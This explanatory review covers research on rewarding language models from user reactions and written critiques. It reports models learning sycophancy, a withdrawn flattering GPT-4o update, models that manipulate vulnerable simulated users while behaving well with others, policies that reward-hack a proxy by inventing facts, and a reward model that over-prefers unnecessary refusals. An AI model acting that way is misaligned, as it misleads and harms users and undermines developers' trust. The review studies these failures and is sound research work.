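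The researchers also made the agent's estimates of future reward more cautious by running the network five times, with different parts switched off at random, and using the lowest estimate. This penalizes responses whose estimates vary more between runs.

### Better reactions and lower ratings

Eighty new people, recruited online, talked to the finished bots and rated each from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. Out of a total of 35, the agent trained without the penalty scored 8.7, the best agent with the penalty scored 12.2, and the pretrained bot, which had no reinforcement learning, scored 16.0. The penalized agents drew more positive reactions than the pretrained bot, so they had learned what they were rewarded for, but people still rated them lower. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the small collection had led the agents to repeat a narrow range of conversations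 that had gone well before.

For each reward, they also trained a separate bot with the penalty. The last column shows how positively users reacted, on a scale where 0 is average.

| Reward | Total rating | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 15.5 | 0.05 |
| Using the same words as the user | 14.6 | −0.18 |
| Upvotes and downvotes | 14.5 | −0.07 |
| User's sentiment | 14.4 | 0.05 |
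| User's laughter | 14.3 | 0.01 |
| Asking questions | 14.1 | 0.09 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | 12.9 | −0.11 |
| Bot's own sentiment | 12.1 | 0.14 |

Each total has a margin of error of about 2, so most of these differences could be chance. Jaques and colleagues conclude that cues in the text work better than votes because people seldom press the buttons, but sentiment and votes are nearly tied in this table. A repeat of the experiment with a better pretrained bot gives their conclusion more support. In that experiment, the bot scored 15.4 when trained on sentiment and 13.0 when trained on votes, both well below its 18.6 without either.

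Most worryingly, the bot trained to sound cheerful (last row) drew the best reactions from users but got the lowest rating. A developer judging only by users' sentiment would have chosen it as the best of the eight bots.

### Grading answers by the next message

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used replies to train a reward model for current language models. Their conversations come from WildChat, a collection of logs from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing what they wrote. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, reads each question, the answer and the user's next message, and sorts that message into one of five classes:

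| Class | Example of the next message | Grade for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral | "Okay, next question." | None |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% were neutral about the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues told the model to choose "neutral" unless it had strong evidence, and then discarded the neutral messages except those that closely resembled an approving message within two turns in the same conversation, which they counted as positive. This added about 12,310 positive labels. They checked 20 cases and found that the reasoning held in 90%.

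Another rule in the prompt lets gpt-oss-120b use its own judgement to grade the answer when a user's message is unclear, giving a good answer a 3 or a poor one a 1. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but its figures suggest that it was common. The 12,310 extra labels enlarged the positive group by 29%, so that group must have ended up with about 55,000 of the 186,000 labels, or nearly 30%. In the sample of 10,000, only about 6% of the messages that expressed an opinion were positive. If gpt-oss-120b's own judgements account for much of the difference, the reward model learned partly from them and partly from users.

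### Training on grades instead of pairs

Preference-based learning needs two answers to the same question, but a user of a chat system normally sees one. Peng and colleagues therefore used ordinal regression, which predicts grades that have an order. The reward model estimates three probabilities: that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is

score = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3)

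Suppose the three probabilities for an answer are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives a score of 2.6. If the user's message earned the answer a 3, the first two statements are true and the third is false, so the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.9, or about 0.72. If the user rejected the answer, all three are false and the loss is −ln 0.1 − ln 0.4 − ln 0.9, or about 3.32. The final score counts each step as one point, which makes the step from rejection to correction as large as the step from correction to engagement. The training loss doesn't require these steps to be equal.

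The researchers compared their model with reward models trained on large sets of preference pairs. In each test, a model picks the best of several answers, and the figures are the percentages it got right. "8B" and "70B" mean that a model has 8 billion or 70 billion parameters.

| Test | WildReward, 8B | Skywork-Reward, 8B | INF-ORM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 70.5 | 92.1 |
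| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 49.3 | 54.0 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 62.2 | 64.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 62.9 | 70.2 |

WildReward's large advantage is on the hard part of RM-Bench, where length and style are misleading and the model has to choose the factually correct answer. Peng and colleagues attribute this to people's complaints about long, wrong answers. They may be right, but WildReward starts from Qwen3, while both of the other models in the table start from Llama 3.1, so part of the advantage may come from the starting model. Separating the two explanations would require training Qwen3 on preference pairs and comparing it with WildReward. Somewhat oddly, WildReward does no better than the others at predicting which answer people prefer, even though it was trained on people's reactions.

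The researchers then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B. Llama wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the reward model was used to pick the best and worst. The researchers trained Llama to favour the best with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reinforcement learning step. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, was used to pick the answers. The largest gains were on two benchmarks scored by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, so they show that GPT-4o-mini rated the new answers higher. Gains on mathematics were smaller, from 83.6 to 87.9 on one test and from 49.6 to 51.6 on another.

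Other researchers rewrite the answers that drew complaints, as Jin and colleagues did in a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning from user conversations. Peng and colleagues describe this method as training directly on pairs of answers, and point out that it produces no reward model, so it can't score answers to new questions. They also dismiss two earlier programs that predict whether a user is satisfied, arguing that a yes-or-no prediction can't rank answers. This is too strong, since such a program can give a probability, and probabilities can rank answers.

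### Rewards of +1, 0 and −1

In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) train a system that helps people with tasks such as booking a hotel. They reward it directly for the user's next emotion, with +1 for a positive emotion, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one. A program simulates the user during training.

Because the user is simulated, the researchers can go back and try several responses at the same point in the conversation. From each response's reward, they subtract the average for these responses, then divide by the standard deviation. If there are two responses and they earn +1 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the rewards become +1 and −1. If every response leads to the same emotion, as when the simulated user is annoyed whatever the system writes, the program discards them all and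 they have no effect on training.

The researchers first trained the system to imitate human operators and then tried different rewards:

| Training | Tasks completed | Average user emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 54.7% | 0.342 |
| Plus the emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 |
| Plus a reward for completing the task | 56.9% | 0.339 |
| Plus both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 |

Training with the emotion reward alone made the simulated users happiest, but the fewest of them got what they needed, and the system left out or invented details more often. Adding the reward for completing the task more than made up for the loss. In a repeat of the experiment with another language model, however, the emotion reward alone raised completion from 47.5% to 49.8%, and both rewards together raised it to 51.2%.

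Real users of the system trained with both rewards also rated their mood after the conversation at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for a version without any emotional training, and 91% said the system had provided everything they asked for, compared with 88%. These gaps are small, with about 100 ratings for each version, and the paper reports statistical significance only against an older system. The share of conversations in which the system asked clarifying questions rose more noticeably, from 53% to 73%.

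### Looking for "thanks" and "redo"

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on a list of words. "Incorrect" and "redo" count as −1, and "thanks" and "continue" count as up to +1. If the user's next message changes the subject, the program shrinks the reward, since a new topic gives little evidence about the last answer.

The system stores each user's stated preferences, such as wanting every step of an algebra problem. This reward adjusts a list of numbers that determines which preferences to retrieve for the next question, and leaves the language model unchanged. This creates a small credit assignment problem, because a complaint may be about the language model's answer rather than the retrieved preferences. Under Hao and colleagues' rule of thumb, when a user is unhappy, retrieval gets 90% of the blame if none of the retrieved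 preferences had much to do with the question, and 20% if a relevant one was retrieved. Without this rule, the numbers for each user grew out of control.

The test used 60 simulated users with 60 sessions each. Compared with a system that writes itself a summary after every session, the new system ran out of turns in fewer sessions (26.4% against 28.8%), and users had to write about 7% less. It also solved slightly more tasks (55.2% against 54.4%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The other two differences are only just significant, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which count only an improvement as evidence. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09 for running out of turns.

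A word list can misjudge whether a comment is positive or negative, as VADER did with advice to a game player. One user wrote, "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". The words "good" and "continue" sound like approval, but the answer had stopped too early.

### What a reply measures

That message comes from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which examines how far such reactions can be trusted. The researchers labelled every user message in about 109 conversations. In the WildChat conversations, they found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in nearly all later ones. Peng and colleagues found it in only 18% of WildChat messages.

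The two papers define feedback differently. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased question or a request for more detail as negative feedback, because the first answer evidently wasn't enough. They would count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a complaint, though the user may just have had a new idea. The stricter definition reduces the risk of mistaking new requests for complaints, but it excludes most of the data. The looser definition is also hard to apply automatically. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback the researchers had marked, and 39% of what it marked was not feedback.

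When a chat system's answers are graded from users' replies, an answer gets a grade only if the user writes again, so the last answer in a conversation never gets one. That answer has often solved the user's problem, but it may also have made the user give up. The grades are also skewed if users complain about bad answers more often than they give thanks for good ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are good, and users give thanks for 2% of the good ones and complain about half of the bad ones. The system would then receive an average of 1.6 thanks and 10 complaints, so only 14% of the feedback would be positive even though 80% of the answers were good.

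Both this and the difficulty of the question matter less if the developer only compares answers to the same question. Users will complain about almost any answer to a hard mathematics problem, and the reward model may learn to give all of those answers low scores, but their order stays the same. The DPO training used only the best and worst of the eight answers to each prompt, so a penalty that applied equally to all eight would have cancelled out.

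The question's own effect on the user's reaction does not cancel out when scores for different questions are compared, yet Peng and colleagues present such comparisons as one of the strengths of their model. They tested it on 948 answers to different questions and found that it predicted whether the user had reacted well or badly much better than models trained on pairs of answers did. They suggest using a single cut-off score to filter out bad answers. But a model could do well on this test just by recognizing the kinds of questions that annoy people. The cut-off would then discard good answers to hard questions and keep mediocre answers to easy ones.

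Bias from politeness and ignorance is harder to remove, because it can favour one answer over another to the same question. People thank the system for wrong answers when they haven't noticed the mistake. An answer with a small, obvious error may therefore get a worse grade than one with a serious error that only an expert would see.

### Users who want the wrong thing

Users sometimes misjudge whether an answer is good. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. On reading them, they saw that users tended to praise the system for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, a collection in which people compare chatbots, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules. An agent that learns from this praise will learn to comply with such requests.

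The reverse also happens, when a user complains about a refusal that was justified. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for such cases, and it corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the total. The effect on the smaller of their two reward models was out of all proportion. The model had to choose between a refusal and an answer, first for harmful requests and then for harmless ones:

| Training labels | Correctly preferred the refusal | Correctly preferred the answer |
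|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| After the correction | 90.4% | 72.0% |

The correction fixed one problem but made the model more likely to prefer unnecessary refusals, which it now does in more than a quarter of the harmless cases. It is an improvement on balance, but it is unsettling that so few labels can move a reward model so far in either direction. The correction also covers only refusals, so a correct date or proof still gets a low grade if a user insists it is wrong.

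In other cases neither the user nor the system is wrong, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives this example and uses a language model to decide which pieces of negative feedback would apply to anyone who asked the same question. Only 47.9% met that test, and a person who checked 165 of the decisions agreed with 86%. So about half of the complaints could help a system that remembers its users, as the one with the word list does, but would mislead a reward model meant for everybody.

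### Whether complaints help at all

Liu and colleagues trained two language models using only whether users' feedback was positive or negative, pushing the models towards answers that users had liked and away from those they had disliked. On WildBench, a set of difficult questions from real users, Vicuna-7B's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from LMSYS and to 24.3 with feedback from WildChat. Mistral-7B's score hardly changed with the LMSYS feedback but rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with the WildChat feedback.

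Liu and colleagues also tried using the content of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to the questions that had led to complaints, either with the complaint in view or from scratch, and the two models were trained on these answers. With WildChat data, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints raised Vicuna's score on a set of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4. They suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which is a disadvantage when the question already states exactly what the user wants.

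Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the complaints are useful and that the usual tests miss it. They took good answers and had a language model insert one mistake in each. In one example, a command that deletes inactive accounts lost the words "WHERE status = 'inactive'", so that it would delete every account. They then asked a large and a small language model to improve the answers, and told them more or less about the problem:

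| What the model was told | Large model fixed it | Small model fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A negative sentiment score gives a system roughly the information in the second row. For both models, that information produced only about a third of the gain from the full comment.

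Real complaints also raised the share of problems fixed, from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. For cases where only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the researchers had another language model choose the better answer. It chose the fixed one in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Language models seem to have trouble recognizing improvements they could not have made themselves, and style easily sways their judgments. Liu and colleagues also used an automatic judge, so their results may understate the value of complaints.

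The size of the understatement is uncertain. In the real conversations, a language model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed with human checkers only a little more often than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some answers it marked as fixed probably were not, and the judge may have been right to reject them. For the inserted mistakes, where agreement was good (a kappa of 0.81), the judge chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. So the blind spot is real, but probably smaller than the 34% figure suggests. The experiment also tested rewriting rather than training, and the researchers only expect the result to carry over to training.

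This is another reason to worry about the rule that let gpt-oss-120b grade answers itself when the user's message was unclear. A user's complaint is most valuable when it reveals something the language model would have missed.

### Learning to flatter

A reward based on users' reactions encourages sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A hint of this came in 2020, when Jaques and colleagues noticed that their trained bots had become more polite, cheerful and supportive, and that those trained to make people laugh were extremely so. They measured the change by counting phrases like "you are the best" and "you're right". Such behavior is harmless, even pleasant, in a casual chat, but it could do harm when a user asks whether to stop taking a medicine.

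The best-known case involves votes instead of text. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, days after release because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. That May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The case is not direct evidence about sentiment rewards, because a thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement of an answer, while a sentiment score is a program's estimate of how a message sounds. But people who feel flattered are more likely to give a thumbs-up and also to write something cheerful.

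A chat system trained on people's reactions gets its only reward from those reactions, or from a reward model's predictions of them, whereas the learner in the shape-collecting game got no reward for praise.

A penalty for drifting from a pretrained model protects less against flattery than against garbled questions. Suppose a user shows the system a weak business plan. Honest criticism draws replies with an average sentiment of −0.3, flattery draws +0.8, and the pretrained model would flatter 10% of the time. Under the same formula as before, the best policy flatters 16% of the time when c is 2 and 96% of the time when c is 0.2. The penalty stops the garbled question because the pretrained model would almost never write one, but flattery is fluent, ordinary English, so the system can move towards it with little penalty.

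Collecting reactions from more people doesn't stop a reward model from learning to favor agreement either. Peng and colleagues found that, with the same amount of data, a reward model learned more when the data came from ten times as many users. This makes sense for odd habits and personal tastes, which differ between users and tend to average out. But most users like being agreed with, so more data will only strengthen that preference in the reward model.

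In the booking system, adding a reward for something other than the user's mood raised completion from 49% to 58%. This approach is harder to use where the risk of flattery is greatest, in conversations about things like a business plan or a quarrel with a friend, because a program can't check advice as easily as it can check whether a hotel booking meets the user's requirements.

The system may also learn to flatter only some people. In a 2024 paper on targeted manipulation, Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, a few of whom would reward harmful behaviour, such as encouragement to give in to an addiction. The models learned to recognize and manipulate these users while behaving well with everyone else, even when they made up only 2% of users. A developer looking at average behaviour could easily miss this. The researchers tried adding safety training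 and filtering out bad examples with another language model. Both helped in some cases, but in others they backfired by making the manipulation subtler.

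## Turning written critiques into rewards for parts of an answer

A user who types "that's wrong" rarely says which sentence is wrong. A reviewer asked for a written critique will usually point to particular words. A program can then reward or penalize only those words, much as the grid experiment labelled single cells. In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a system for language models.

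### From a critique to a list of phrases

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Text2Grad gives each token in an answer a reward of +1 if the reviewer praised it, −1 if the reviewer criticized it and 0 otherwise.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o acts as the reviewer instead of a person. It reads the question and the answer, reasons step by step about the answer's strengths and weaknesses, and writes a one-paragraph critique. It then quotes the phrases the critique discusses and sorts them into good and poor. For summaries, it may quote at most two of each.

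GPT-4o does the hard part, deciding which words a criticism concerns, when it chooses what to quote. Because the quotations have to be exact, a program can find them in the answer with a text search. It then gives every token in a quoted phrase the same reward. Between 0.9% and 2.5% of the phrases did not occur in the answer, and the program dropped them.

This works less well when the answer leaves something out. In one example, GPT-4o criticized a summary for omitting a writer's fear that a publisher might reject the manuscript. No phrase in the summary corresponds to that fear, so GPT-4o marked "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor. The prompt allows it to mark phrases that more important content could replace. But penalizing those phrases teaches the model to leave them out, without necessarily teaching it to mention the fear.

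### A reward model that writes

The policy produces new answers throughout training, and each one needs a critique. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate GPT-4o's critiques and lists of phrases. This smaller model serves as the reward model, but it outputs text, so the program converts its lists of phrases into numbers.

The reward model imitates GPT-4o better on some tasks than on others. For code, GPT-4o had also marked 84% of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor. For open-ended questions, the figure was only 46%, and the reward model found just 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor. Yet when three people checked 100 cases from each task, they accepted 94% of the annotations for code and 82% of those for open-ended questions. Both results could hold if a long answer contains many phrases that a reviewer could fairly criticize,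 because two good reviewers would then often choose different ones.

### One wrong sentence out of three

Suppose a model writes, "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969. Neil Armstrong and Yuri Gagarin walked on the surface. Michael Collins stayed in orbit." A reviewer comments, "The second sentence is wrong." Text2Grad gives the second sentence a reward of −1 and the other two a reward of 0. A system with one score for the whole answer would give a single reward of −1 at the end of the answer.

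Text2Grad uses PPO, which raises or lowers the probability of each token according to an estimate of its advantage. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each sentence as a single step and ignore what the program expected. The estimate for a step is then its own reward plus all later rewards, each shrunk by 5% for every step of delay:

advantage = r₁ + 0.95 × r₂ + 0.95² × r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the step itself, r₂ the reward for the next step, and so on.

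| Sentence | Reward from the critique | Advantage | Reward from one score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landed in 1969 (right) | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Armstrong and Gagarin (wrong) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Collins in orbit (right) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The correct sentence about Collins gets the most blame with one score but none with the critique. The sentence about 1969 gets blamed in both cases, because PPO also penalizes early words that may have led to later mistakes.

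The full method also subtracts the reward that a separate network, the value function, predicted at each point. Over many attempts, the blame on the first sentence should then roughly cancel out, as long as that sentence doesn't affect whether the second is right. As in the chat experiments, a penalty for drifting from the original model applies to every token.

GPT-4o could be more precise than this reviewer and quote only "Yuri Gagarin", which would spare Armstrong.

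### What the phrase rewards gained

Wang and colleagues tested Text2Grad on summarizing Reddit posts, writing Python programs and answering open-ended questions. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording follows a human-written one, and AlpacaEval gives the percentage of comparisons in which a model's answers beat a reference model's.

| Training | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Programs solved, four tests | Open questions, AlpacaEval |
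|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.195 | 61.1% | 22.6% |
| PPO with one score per answer | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
| Text2Grad without step-by-step reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6% |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7% |

Text2Grad also beat DPO and a method that imitates answers rewritten after feedback. Each training step took 9% to 11% longer than with PPO, and GPT-4o's annotations cost about $73 in total.

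The gains over PPO on code are uneven. On MBPP+, one of the four tests, the advantage was 5.8 points. On HumanEval+, the paper's text reports an advantage of 3.6 points, but its table shows 61.6% against PPO's 61.0%, a difference of one problem out of 164.

Assigning rewards to particular words helps only if they are the right words. In the row without reasoning, GPT-4o marked phrases without first explaining what was wrong, and the trained model solved fewer programs than it had before training.

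More labels didn't help either. With about 70% of the tokens in each summary labelled instead of about 30%, ROUGE-L fell to 0.196, about where it had started. Many of the extra labels were on words such as "the" and "of", which are seldom good or bad in themselves.

They also tried dividing the reward unevenly within each phrase. Favouring nouns and verbs gave 0.237, and favouring the first words gave 0.253, both well below the 0.291 for equal rewards. The uniform-sentiment assumption therefore seems to be a good rule within a phrase that a reviewer has picked out.

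The comparison with PPO isn't quite fair, because PPO's reward model learned from preferences, while Text2Grad's learned from GPT-4o's explanations. Some of the gain could come from GPT-4o's knowledge rather than the finer rewards. But with the human-written feedback in the Reddit collection, Text2Grad scored 0.286, nearly as high as with GPT-4o's feedback and still above PPO. For summaries, at least, the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o as the critic. Nobody has shown the same for code or open-ended questions.

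### The right choice for a bad reason

People's critiques play a larger part in a system from another group, at Alibaba. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that read two answers, write a critique of both and choose the better one. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever the model's choice matches a person's. But there are only two choices, so a model can often earn the reward by guessing.

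In one example, the judge compared two explanations of the French Revolution. It chose the one people preferred, but wrote that both were factually correct and that its choice was better structured. The human reviewer had rejected the other explanation for its historical errors. A reward based only on the choice would reinforce the judge's mistake about the facts.

Flawed critiques were common even when the judge made the correct choice. Among correct choices, the share with a flawed critique was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on choices alone. These figures may be somewhat too high, because a critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from the human one, and a judge can have a good reason that the person didn't mention. On mathematics problems, by contrast, the models rarely reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

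Their remedy is a bonus for agreeing with the human critique. A language model, GPT-5 mini, lists the core arguments in both critiques, leaving out minor quibbles, and counts the matches. The measure of agreement is the F1 score, here applied to arguments instead of labels:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judge's arguments that the person also made, and recall is the share of the person's arguments that the judge found. Suppose the person made two core arguments and the judge made three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. If the judge had made only the matching argument, precision would be 1 and F1 would be 0.67. The judge earns the bonus only if F1 is above 0.5, so it does better to find one real flaw than to list every possible complaint. The researchers report that using recall alone tended to lead to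 reward hacking.

The full reward is 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a right choice, and 1 plus the bonus for a right choice with a sound critique. A badly formatted answer gets −1. The judge was less accurate when wrong choices could also get the bonus.

The researchers checked 49 critiques themselves and then asked GPT-5 mini whether each one was sound. It was right 49% of the time, whereas comparing each critique's core arguments with those in the human critique was right 86% of the time. Although the sample is small, the large gap suggests that the human critiques supply something GPT-5 mini lacks.

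Few datasets include human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus for data without them. They kept updating MetaRM during training because the judge's style of criticism changes. Giving the bonus only on data with critiques worked worse than never giving it, probably because work of the same quality then received different rewards depending on whether the data had critiques.

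### How much the human critiques helped

Across seven tests, the judge trained with critiques chose the better answer 63.4% of the time on average, a modest improvement on the 61.6% for a judge trained on choices alone. (The paper's printed average is 64.8%, but the seven results in its table average 63.4%.)

The effect was larger when the researchers used the judges to train models or select answers. They trained a language model with each judge and had other language models compare the two models' answers. The model trained with the critique-based judge won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%. Its answers were also shorter, so it didn't win by writing more.

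Each judge also picked the best of several programs for every problem in HumanEval+. Without selection, the model solved 77.1% of the problems.

| Programs to choose from | Judge trained on choices alone | Judge trained with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

With the judge trained on choices alone, having more programs to choose from made the results slightly worse, even though it should make a correct one easier to find. This is presumably because a larger set is also more likely to include a wrong program that the judge rates highly.

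### When a proxy reward stops working

The same thing happens in training when a policy exploits the gap between a reward model and what people want. Researchers call this over-optimization, and they call the reward model a proxy.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared a proxy reward model's scores with those of two stronger reward models that took no part in the training. By the end, 41% to 66% of the increase in the proxy's score was not matched by the stronger models' scores. What the policy learned depended on the proxy's weakness. One proxy gave high scores to confident details, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and companies in at least 97% of tests. Another favoured signs of diligence, and its policies often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. True quality mostly levelled off rather than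 collapsing, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for drifting from the original model.

One remedy, which Christiano and colleagues used, is to keep collecting feedback and updating the proxy during training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how little expert feedback this requires. They had Qwen3-8B write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans for AI safety experiments. Claude Opus, a stronger model, stood in for a human expert and wrote a long critique of each piece and gave it a score. The proxy was another copy of the model being trained.

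In one version, the expert's critiques go into the proxy's prompt:

1. The expert criticizes some of the policy's latest work.
2. A language model turns the critiques into a marking guide for the proxy. The program tries 10 or 20 such guides and keeps the three whose scores agree best with the expert's.
3. The policy trains on the proxy's scores for 50 steps.
4. The expert scores 100 new pieces. If its average score has fallen significantly, training stops and the program writes new guides. Otherwise the policy trains for another 50 steps.

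The early stop matters because Ye and Benton found over-optimization hard to reverse once it had happened.

In the other version, they retrain the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. This proxy is more reliable, so they update it at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps instead of waiting for problems to appear.

### How much expert feedback this saves

As a benchmark, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which required on the order of 100,000 scores. This raised the expert's rating by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each method achieved and how much less expert feedback it needed.

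| Method | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy never renewed | 8% | 39% |
| Critiques in the proxy's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times less feedback | Up to 35%, with 30 times less |
| Proxy retrained on critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times less, or 100%, with 3 times less | 100%, with 10 times less |

Retraining the proxy is clearly the better method. For plans, marking guides did no better than a proxy with no expert guidance, so the 30-fold saving there applies to a method that didn't help. For stories, nearly all the improvement came before the second set of guides.

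When Ye and Benton retrained the proxy to predict only the expert's scores, the policy over-optimized within 200 steps after every renewal, even though this proxy had as much data as the most heavily trained of the others. When they gave the proxy the expert's written feedback without the scores, it worked as well as with both, so an expert who only writes comments may be enough.

Even the reduced numbers of critiques would be a lot for a human expert to write. The retraining that used the fewest critiques began with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each renewal. At ten minutes each, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. Claude is probably more consistent than a panel of human writers would be.

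### Training on the words themselves

All these methods end by converting the critique into numbers. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* orders methods by how much of the critique they keep, from preference learning, which reduces it to a single number, to training the model on the full text.

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for training models on written feedback without first reducing it to a scalar (a single number). They point out that a correct but redundant answer and a compact one full of typos could both score 0.8.

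Their method puts the feedback in front of the question and trains the model to write the answer that received it. An answer that a reviewer called incoherent becomes an example of what to write when someone asks for an incoherent answer, so bad answers are useful too. To get a good answer, the user puts praise in front of the question. In theory, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to

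original probability of the answer × probability that the answer would receive this feedback

Suppose the original model writes a good answer 10% of the time, and reviewers write "correct and clear" about 80% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. Good answers with that comment make up 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of all answers, and bad answers with it make up 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. With "correct and clear" in front of the question, the model would write a good answer 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64% of the time.

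After this stage, the model answers new questions, each preceded by praise. A reviewer comments on the answers, and the model trains on the new answers paired with their comments. GPT-5 nano was the reviewer throughout.

The model learned what the feedback meant. It solved 68.5% of a set of mathematics problems when prompted with praise and 17.1% when prompted with harsh criticism. Across five mathematics tests, it averaged 28.8% after the first stage, less than the 30.4% for a model trained only on correct answers. After both stages it averaged 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% for GRPO trained on GPT-5 nano's scores. Any advantage over scalar rewards would have to come from tasks where answers are hard to score, unlike mathematics.

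### Learning from a second attempt

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains by using critiques alongside a scalar reward. They object that rewards for phrases, as in Text2Grad, still reduce the text to numbers. In their set-up, a model with 8 billion parameters answers a question, receives a critique from a language model with 235 billion parameters, and tries again.

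Users want a good answer on the first attempt, when there is no critique. One of the two methods, self-distillation, therefore trains the model to give its second answer in response to the question alone. The weight on each second answer is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. Suppose one of four first answers is right, for an average of 0.25. A correct second answer then gets a weight of 0.75, and a wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO would instead subtract the average reward of the second answers, so if all four were right, every weight would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from its corrections.

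The other method, feedback modelling, adds to ordinary reinforcement learning by training the model to predict the critique of its own answer. This gives the model something to learn from every wrong answer.

| Test, first attempt only | GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
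| MATH500 | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The gains were very large on puzzles and small on mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems. Merely showing the model critiques during ordinary reinforcement learning did not help on Knights and Knaves, where its first attempts were right 35.2% of the time. Self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence indicating only whether the answer was correct.

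### In defence of numbers

Advocates of scalar rewards can point out that both methods still use them. Song and colleagues use a reward to weight the second answers. Luo and colleagues use correctness to choose which answers to train on, and GPT-5 nano's scores to choose which comments count as praise.

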